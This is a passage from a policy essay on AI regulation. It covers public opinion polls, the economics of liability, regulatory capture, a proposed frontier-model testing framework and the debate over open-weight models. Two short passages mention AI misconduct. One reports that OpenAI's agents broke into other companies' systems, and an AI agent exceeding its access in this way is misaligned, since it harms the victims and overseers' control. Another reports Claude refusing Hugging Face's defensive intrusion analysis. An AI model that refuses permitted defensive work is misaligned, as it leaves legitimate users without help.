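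Those 12 points understate how often people preferred safety when they had the choice. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. One of the two had to win, so these pairs contribute exactly 50% to the average whatever people think about safety. The other 57% of pairs must account for the whole gap, and the arithmetic works out if a safety proposal beat an innovation proposal about 61% of the time:

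0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%

This is still much closer than 78% to 8%, partly because both proposals in a pair were forms of regulation. Even the innovation proposals scored above the midpoint on a 1-to-7 scale. Innovation also sounds more attractive than "no regulation". And some respondents were barely reading, since about 39% failed a demanding attention check; excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

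Respondents chose the proposal in the first of two columns 56% of the time, and this order affected their choices more than whether governments or companies would write the rules. This suggests that many respondents held these preferences lightly. The order doesn't distort the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both columns.

The pooled figures also conceal large differences between countries. The table gives the gap between marginal means in percentage points.

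| Country | Safety over innovation | Who should write the rules | Where the rules should apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | Government, by 5 | Internationally, by 3 |
| Germany | 21 | Government, by 6 | Internationally, by 4 |
| United States | 17 | Government, by 3 | No difference |
| South Africa | 14 | Firms, by 3 (could be chance) | Internationally, by 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | Firms, by 3 | Internationally, by 5 |
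| India | 3 (could be chance) | Government, by 2 (could be chance) | Internationally, by 5 |
| China | 1 (could be chance) | Government, by 10 | Nationally, by 4 |

Chinese respondents showed almost no preference for safety over innovation, yet they agreed more strongly than people in any other country surveyed that AI needs regulation, and they had the clearest preference for government control. Brazilians wanted safety but leaned slightly towards letting technology firms write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

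Class also mattered. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than people with none of these, by 8.5 points, and favoured government over firms more strongly, by about the same amount. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the officials and advisers who draft AI laws may be less cautious than the public but no more supportive of self-regulation. Heavy use of AI may also weaken support for some duties on companies. Fathom found that the heaviest users split only 52% to 46% on whether AI companies should have to contribute to public benefit.

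The American result on international rules matches other surveys in which support shrinks when people have to choose. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported shared safety standards with other countries and 26% opposed them. That question included arguments on both sides, but respondents didn't have to reject another policy. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), voters had to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans chose independence, and independents split evenly. Fox's pollsters sampled randomly from a national voter file, so an unusual set of volunteers can't explain the division.

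Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is badly out of line with what Americans want. The evidence is fairly strong on safety but weaker on who should write the rules, where the gap is only 3 points. Real laws are also harder to sort than the invented ones, because nearly every AI bill claims to promote both safety and innovation.

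### The study that found 38%

One result seems to contradict most of these findings. In March 2025, Short and Casper asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York how much they supported 18 proposals for regulating AI. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025) reports that average support for proposals to slow the overall pace of AI development was 38%. Yet 77% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, and the AI Policy Institute has reported that 82% preferred slowing AI development and 8% speeding it up.

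Hostility to regulation can't explain the low support. A majority of the 300 respondents supported each of the other 17 proposals, and 75% of all answers were "support" or "strong support". Labelling AI-generated content had the most support, at 91%. The study also came out of MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI alignment and governance, so opponents of regulation did not design it to show low support.

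The sample was small and narrow, but chance alone doesn't fully explain the difference. With 300 people, random error would usually shift a figure of 38% by no more than about six points in either direction. Working-class adults from three states could still differ from the country as a whole. All three states lean Democratic, and liberals in the sample supported the proposals more often than conservatives did, by an average of 80% to 67%. If slowing AI divided people the same way, a national sample would have produced an even lower figure.

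The date probably explains some of the gap, since the later polls followed a year of rapid progress and publicised security incidents. But people supported a slowdown well before March 2025. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour of slowing development and 8% in favour of speeding it up. In the AIMS survey of the same year, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. The 72% and 49% results are 23 points apart, and they come from surveys with different questions and different samples.

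The wording is therefore the most likely main cause. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up, and hardly anyone wants to speed it up. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and offered four speeds. Short and Casper asked whether people supported slowing AI as an aim of regulation, in a list that also included many more specific rules. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast can still doubt that the government should slow it, especially after approving a dozen other ways of making it safer. The 38% support also doesn't mean that 62% were opposed, since some people may have given a neutral answer.

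People seem more willing to tolerate slower AI development as a side effect of regulation than to make it the goal of a law. This is consistent with the collapse in support for a ban when respondents could choose standards instead, and with the large majorities in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls who would accept slower development in exchange for safety rules. Settling the question would require a survey that describes the slowdown as a side effect to a random half of its sample and as the goal to the other half.

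### Disclosure and open weights as alternatives

None of these surveys offered respondents the policies proposed by companies and researchers who defend open weights. These defenders rarely oppose all rules. Many accept a duty to publish test results, and some accept much more. The 78% to 8% result against "no regulation" is therefore weak evidence about whether the public would reject their position.

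In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, the option closest to a disclosure-based approach was light-touch oversight. The government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would step in mainly after problems occurred. Only 20% chose this option, but it did not require companies to publish anything, and an advocate of disclosure could fairly object that publication would make companies' own tests credible. Transparency rules appeared only in the data-centre questions, grouped with other possible guardrails. In a separate question, 69% supported protecting AI company employees who report safety risks to the government, even after reading that this could help them leak company secrets.

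After reading the arguments, 74% of the Maryland respondents wanted companies to tell the government on request how they had trained their decision-making AI. The Program for Public Consultation presented this disclosure as an aid to tests and audits, not a replacement for them, and the information would have gone to officials instead of the public. Disclosure was slightly less popular than the tests. This is some evidence against the assumption that people see it as the milder option, though a majority had also found the argument about companies' privacy convincing.

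Verasight found 89% support for publishing test results and 89% for independent review, so at least 78% of respondents must have supported both. These figures don't show which one they would keep if Congress could pass only one.

There is even less evidence on open weights. The Lundgren and Tallberg experiment and the Maryland questions on decision-making AI did not cover them. The closest evidence comes from an AI Policy Institute survey, in which 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's advantage mattered more in AI policy, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public. The institute also found that 70% supported making developers protect their systems against foreign governments. America's enemies can download open weights, so many of these voters might object to publishing the weights of the most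 powerful models. But the institute did not mention publication in its questions or tell respondents that Chinese companies already give away strong models or that open models can be cheaper to use.

A conjoint experiment would suit the question well. Researchers could randomly vary whether the public can download a model, whether it has passed an independent test and whether its developer has published the results. They could then measure how much passing the test raises support for releasing the weights, and whether publishing the results without such a test raises support at all.

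## The theoretical case for binding rules

Binding rules could be popular without making AI safer. The main reason to expect them to work comes from the economics of accidents, which economists developed with hazards such as nuclear power stations in mind. A developer collects the income from a powerful model, but strangers would bear most of the harm if someone used it to build a weapon. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing harm to others.

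The traditional remedy is liability. Victims sue for damages, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell names four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. For AI catastrophes, the argument for regulation rests mainly on the second consideration, since a company might be unable to pay for all the harm.

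### Harm larger than the company

Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses this example to show why liability deters too little when the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. His earlier paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares the total that society should want to minimise with the total that a company facing lawsuits will minimise:

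Society: x + p(x) × h

Company: x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. The company's assets are y, and q is the chance that victims sue. The company can't pay more than it has, so it counts only the smaller of h and y.

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $20 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The chance of this catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a safety programme costing $100 million a year would halve it. Suppose also that victims would certainly sue and that the developer is liable for any harm it causes, however careful it was. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

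| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the programme | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the programme | $500 million | $10 million |
| Yearly saving from the programme | $500 million | $10 million |
| Yearly cost of the programme | $100 million | $100 million |

The programme would benefit society by five times its cost, but the company would spend $100 million on it and save only $10 million. If victims had only an even chance of bringing a case, the company would save $5 million, and it would need $200 billion in assets before the programme paid for itself.

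Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precautions a court expects owes nothing, even if an accident follows. The programme would then remove the developer's whole expected liability instead of half, and it would pay for itself if the company had at least $100 billion. Shavell finds more generally that a negligence rule reduces the problem, but companies with few enough assets still choose to be careless.

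Insurance doesn't easily solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that they would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell shows that this can backfire if insurers can't see how careful their customers are, because an insured company has less to lose. Requiring a minimum level of assets would shut out companies that could afford the expected harm of their activity but not the worst case.

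Regulation avoids the problem of limited assets by requiring precautions before anything goes wrong. But the regulator may not know which precautions each company needs. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator has to set one standard for companies that pose different risks, so the safest companies spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little.

He gives an example in which accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000. When companies had $80,000 and faced a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone did better than the best single standard. Combining the two did better still, and the required spending on care could fall from about $86 to $70 because the threat of lawsuits led most companies to do more than the minimum. When companies had $60,000 and faced a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the standard did better than liability, and adding liability brought no further benefit.

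A possible AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, only more extreme. Liability can still give a developer reason to prevent ordinary harms that it can afford to pay for. But for the largest harms, prevention would depend almost entirely on a safety standard, so mistakes in the standard would have serious consequences.

### Competition, and harm that nobody can undo

A developer might want to be careful even if no court could make it pay damages, but competition makes caution harder. Suppose two equally advanced developers could each spend three months testing a model before release. If both test, neither loses ground, but if only one does, its rival has the newest model on the market for three months. Each may therefore skip the tests whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma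 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position. A binding rule resolves the dilemma by requiring both to test.

Despite this dilemma, a company can stop without a law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, and Axios quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and testing is meant to find the danger earlier.

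*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July, addresses the same problem. The signatories wanted the US government to help create technical tools and governance methods for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They worried that companies may be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed along with ordinary staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

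The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now or a test that every model must pass. Still, they work for competing companies, and they asked a government to help with something that each company could in principle do alone. One would expect this if they thought that slowing down alone would be too costly or achieve too little.

Finally, courts award damages after the harm, which is good enough when money can repair it, but money can't reverse an epidemic. A pathogen replicates, spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small release can become a large one without any further effort by the attacker. Because allowing such a release is a permanent mistake, while waiting unnecessarily only loses time, it makes sense to accept some delay in order to learn more.

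Delay can also do permanent harm. If months of testing hold back a model that would have sped up the search for a treatment, some patients will die in the meantime. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports testing for a few extreme dangers much better than it supports holding back every new model until someone has proved it safe.

### Amodei's proposal for aviation-style testing

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules of this narrower kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that disclosure was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a detailed law might have missed the main dangers. He thinks that changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he describes as a threat to the financial system and critical infrastructure. He now wants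 the United States to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with mandatory technical tests and government power to block or reverse a release.

The details are in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It covers developers that meet two conditions:

- They develop models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

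These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would report critical incidents to a government agency within 15 days. They would also have to protect their models' weights from theft. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

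Each developer would have to start bringing in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

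Anthropic is less definite about blocking. Its framework offers lawmakers "a range of options" and says they could start with a lighter approach. In the main option, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Possible checks include requiring the agency to go to court first and barring it from acting on its own risk assessment.

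An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified the design. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, doesn't clearly require an outside evaluator to finish its work before a model comes out, since the evaluator mainly reviews a twice-yearly report. A dangerous model could therefore be in use before the agency had grounds to act. Lawmakers who accept the argument from irreversible harm would probably want to close that gap, especially for open-weight models, which their developers can't recall.

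According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the ideas in Amodei's essay went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering when he published it. The article also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already made that accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. The idea behind the charge goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper.

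Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Established companies value it because the state can keep out competitors. A cash subsidy is worth less to them, since new companies will enter the industry to claim a share. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

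Stigler's study of trucks is a closer parallel to the dispute over open weights, because it concerned an old industry and a new technology. In the early 1930s all 48 American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were stricter where railway journeys were shorter, and trucks therefore competed more directly with the railways, and looser where more farmers owned trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry only half as much as one that served a single station and so didn't compete with the railway.

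A rule on AI could work the same way. For instance, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would be much harder for open-weight developers to meet than for closed ones. Closed developers that support the requirement may sincerely believe in it, but they would also benefit from it.

Stigler's evidence doesn't show that safety rules are usually a disguise, however, and an anniversary article in ProMarket says that "Stigler overclaims". States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which suggests that concern about road damage influenced the weight limits, though he noted that the cause could run the other way. Regulation also doesn't always favour the largest companies. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use of oil and the largest 3.8%, because small companies had more political influence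 than their size would suggest.

The economist Sam Peltzman takes a more moderate view, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can protect the public and still reduce competition. Large companies can bear the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. This can happen without anyone capturing the regulator, as long as complying costs about the same for large and small companies.

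### What a size threshold changes

Suppose complying with an AI safety law costs $10 million a year for evaluators, lawyers and security staff, whatever the developer's size. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers all developers and then if it covers only those with revenue above $500 million. Suppose also that none of the three smaller developers in the table spends more than $1 billion on research.

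| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost if everyone is covered | Cost with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | None |
| $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without a threshold, the burden on the smallest developer is a thousand times the burden on the largest, and the smallest would probably have to stop training models. With the threshold, it pays nothing, which is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's proposal would crush start-ups. The company has also raised its proposed threshold. In 2025, when it was proposing only disclosure rules, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million.

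The threshold is less helpful to a company growing into a serious competitor. The developer with $600 million still bears a burden more than 30 times heavier than the one with $20 billion. In practice, large developers would probably spend more because they have more models to test, which would narrow the gap.

A developer's size is also an imperfect sign of danger. A developer with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt even if it trained a model with ten times the computing power of Anthropic's threshold. The computing threshold will also become less useful if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. But a regulator can apply such a threshold only after someone has tested the model.

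The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for rules that apply to companies, rather than to individual models, based on features such as total yearly spending on AI research or computing power. Spending is easier to measure than danger, and a developer couldn't escape the rules by keeping each model just under a technical limit. A small company with an unusually efficient method would still fall outside the rules.

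Exempting small developers also conflicts with the argument from liability. The companies with the fewest assets have the least to lose in court, so by Shavell's reasoning they need regulation most. The exemption makes sense as long as only rich companies can train models capable of catastrophic harm. If smaller companies become able to train such models too, lawmakers will have to accept either a heavier burden on those companies or a gap in protection.

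### Rules written by people who know less

AI companies know much more about their models than any regulator does. Amodei agrees that this objection, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, has force, and he has seen a similar problem inside his own company. He says that if Anthropic commits itself to a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it will very likely spend most of its effort on requirements that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the largest risks. Anthropic can revise its own policy, but Congress would find it much harder to revise a law.

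One reply is that regulators can learn, since incident reports and evaluators' reviews would give an agency information that it now lacks. A regulator might also know something about the risk that companies can't see, a case Shavell considers in an extension of his 1983 model. Intelligence about who is trying to build biological weapons might be an example. If companies underestimate the danger, a standard can correct their mistake.

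A more immediate problem, which Anthropic admits, is that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist to do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's framework, published eight days before Anthropic's, for specifying preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds and the institutions that would assess models. If a law required a test before anyone knew how to do it well, companies would bear the cost of compliance without the public becoming much safer.

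Waiting until the tests are good is also risky, because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei also cites this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. He proposes starting with disclosure, using what it reveals to write narrow rules, and tightening them if the danger grows. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

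Flexible rules give officials more discretion, which they could misuse. Within days of Amodei's essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Opponents of a blocking power can cite this as a sign that a government might use it abruptly. Supporters can reply that the government evidently has such power already, and that a law covering only four named risks, with court review, would restrain it.

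### Foreign rivals

American rules would bind American companies first, and a Chinese competitor could catch up while they ran tests. The length of the delay depends on the rule. A few weeks of testing would set a company back a few weeks at most, but a long licensing process could erase its lead.

Amodei would instead protect the lead through a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and agrees on compatible safety standards, so that a company doesn't face different tests in every country. He thinks American export controls on chips account for much of the country's present lead. If he is right, the United States can accept some delay and stay ahead. But his argument depends on the controls continuing to work and on other governments joining the coalition, and a testing law can't guarantee either.

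The objection also applies to safety. Testing an American model prevents little harm if an attacker can download an equally dangerous foreign one. The benefit of a national rule therefore depends partly on how far the models it covers are ahead of those anyone can already get.

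## The theoretical case for open-weight models

Companies that defend open weights argue in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, their letter of 24 July 2026, that downloadable models spread the benefits of AI and can make it safer. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the letter was a response to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

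Three days later Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website. He accepted the signatories' economic arguments and rejected their main claims about security.

| Argument for open weights | Amodei's response |
|---|---|
| More organisations can afford advanced AI | Agrees |
| Competition increases | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customers control their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees that customers gain control |
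| More people can find flaws and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Defenders get models as capable as the attackers' | Thinks attackers may gain more, above all in biology |
| Society doesn't depend on a few closed models that could fail | No direct reply in the post |

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the computers. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz signed too, as did companies like Uber and Spotify, which can save money if AI gets cheaper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a company can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something else that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, as when a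 software firm gives away a program and sells technical support. This incentive doesn't explain every signature, since Google and OpenAI rely mainly on closed models.

Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Next Web quotes a critic who thought Anthropic had refused to sign because open weights compete with its business. Amodei admits that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Companies on both sides have a lot of money at stake, so their motives are weak evidence of which side is right.

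### Access, competition and control

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. One person's use of a copy doesn't stop others from using the model. If a developer charges much more than the cost of running the model, some people who could benefit from it will go without it. With open weights, a small team can adapt an existing model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. The signatories also expect organisations to save money by using small specialised models for routine work and paying for frontier models only when they need them.

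One objection to openness is that companies will spend less on research if competitors can copy the results. Bostrom argues that a rule forcing companies to be open could slow progress by removing the profits that pay for research. He thinks voluntary releases are more likely to speed progress up, although he cites an economic model in which even a charitable release discourages so much commercial research that growth falls. The objection has less force against the signatories because they want permission to publish weights, not a requirement to do so.

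On competition, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain why Amodei's qualification is reasonable. Open weights let more companies compete to build products on top of a model, but they do much less to help a company train its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models, 3.3 million hours of chip time, would have cost about $6 million in early 2024. They also doubt that open models would make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the overall effect of open weights on competition as a key gap in the evidence.

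Customers have more control over an open-weight model because they can run it on their own machines. A hospital doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company, and a drone doesn't have to wait for a distant data centre to respond. The developer also can't take the model away. Axios reports that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. A customer with downloaded weights could have kept working. Scientists can also repeat an experiment on an open-weight model after its developer has retired it, which they can't do with a closed model.

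The signatories admit that this permanence has a drawback, since the developer can't recall the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. Customers can rely on an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw it, but this also means nobody can undo a dangerous release.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

The signatories support their claim that openness can improve safety by comparing open weights with open-source software, which runs much of the internet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that anyone can examine an open system, while only the developer of a closed model can see its inner workings.

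Each step of fixing a security flaw is harder with a model than with an open-source program. When someone finds a flaw in a program, they can usually trace it to particular lines of code. A programmer rewrites those lines, other people check the change, and the project publishes a new version.

Outsiders can look for flaws in an open-weight model more freely than in a closed one because they can switch off safeguards that would block an experiment. But the weights are billions of numbers, which are harder to inspect than code written by a programmer. To find out where a bias came from, outsiders may also need the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. Bengio and colleagues conclude that wider access makes the discovery of flaws more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Attackers can also look for flaws, and what they learn may help them find weaknesses in similar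 closed models.

Developers usually fix a flaw in a model by training it further and testing it again, since nobody can confirm the fix by reading the new weights. A company that runs a closed model can then give every user the corrected version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so products built on the old weights may keep the flaw.

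Open-source software also has this problem, because many people run old versions. But users of a program normally want the fix, since the flaw exposes them to attack. Users of an AI model would also want a fix if criminals could trick the model into revealing private data. But if the flaw is that the model will help people build a weapon, a user who wants that help will keep the old copy or remove the safeguards from the new one. The software analogy therefore fails for flaws that let users endanger other people.

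Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give a more general reason for caution in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about publishing their own work. The effect of publishing depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway.

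There is still a good argument for letting outsiders examine models. Bostrom suggests that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside scrutiny might therefore improve safety more than it speeds up development. But a developer can invite scrutiny without publishing the weights, by giving auditors full access before release or by releasing the model to gradually larger groups. However, the developer may then choose who examines the model.

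### Attackers and defenders

The signatories also argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. A closed model can refuse defensive work because its safeguards may not distinguish defence from attack. Brookings gives the example of Hugging Face, whose investigators turned to an open-weight model when Claude refused to do much of the analysis of July's intrusion.

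Whether equal access to AI tools favours defenders depends on how quickly they can act on what the tools find. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and both sides have an AI tool that finds the same 18 of them. If the defenders use it first and repair all 18, the attackers' copy finds nothing they can use. But if the repairs take six months to reach users, the attackers can exploit those 18 flaws in the meantime.

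Kapoor and colleagues were fairly optimistic about this kind of automated search in 2024, because defenders have better access to their own systems and attackers already had other software for finding flaws. But the researchers assumed that defenders would invest in the tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance. The hacking abilities that Amodei describes in Claude Mythos Preview are a reason to recheck the second assumption.

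Amodei worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. No government can vaccinate a population in the few days it takes a software company to send a fix to millions of computers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

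The counterargument is that a lack of information may not be what stops people from making biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They suggest that safeguards at later stages may offer stronger protection. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whatever model the customer used. However, the two studies tested much weaker models than those of 2026, and a model that can guide someone through laboratory problems gives practical help as well as information.

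Anthropic's alternative is to give defenders access without publishing the weights. Through Project Glasswing, it lets vetted organisations use its cyber models early to find and repair flaws. This is a good answer to the claim that defenders need open weights, but only for the defenders Anthropic accepts. A volunteer software project outside the programme would have to use whatever other models it could get.

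Amodei wants pre-release tests to establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model, but tests can answer only part of that question. They can show whether it helps a novice work with a dangerous virus, but not how soon a vaccine would follow or how many companies would install a security update.

### What one more release adds

A model's dangerous abilities matter less if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it and work through two examples.

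| Step | Searching software for flaws | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who might do what | Hackers acting alone, in small groups or for a state | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
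| Assess existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Non-experts can use models tuned to depict a particular person, and there are documented victims |
| Ask how easily society can respond | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
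| State the assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| **Marginal risk in 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

These examples show why general claims that open models are safe or dangerous aren't very useful. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six studies alone could not show that open models increased the risk, but their gaps don't show that the risk was low.

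How much risk an open-weight model adds also depends on what it is compared with. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads may add little to what a web search would find. It may add more compared with a closed model whose developer bans suspicious users, unless those users can easily get round the ban. A developer can also compare its model with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. By that standard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b added little biological risk. It performed about as well as existing Chinese open-weight models on a biological-risk test before its release in 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

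The trouble with comparing each model with the last one is that small increases add up. Suppose the risk before any release is 100, in invented units, and each of five releases adds 10% to the risk left by the one before:

100 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 161

Every developer can truthfully claim to have added only 10% to the risk, even though the total has risen by 61%. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection to judging releases one at a time. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares the problem to boiling a frog and recommends first setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk. Better defences can offset the increases, and the last row of the table assumes that society cuts the risk by 10% after each release.

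| Release | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no new defences | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Risk with new defences | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 |

If the limit were 130 and defences stayed the same, a regulator would have to refuse the third release. Its developer could fairly complain that the first two had used up most of the allowance, and refusing it would not remove the risk they had added. Real decisions would be harder, since nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack this precisely. A regulator can use marginal risk to judge how much one release matters, but would still have to decide how much risk to accept in total.

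Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't cover the benefits or unforeseen dangers. A comparison made on release day can also become outdated as people fine-tune the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.

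### Mandatory testing without a ban

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He sees little point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also thinks the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that its developer trained in secret and gave only to the army and security services.

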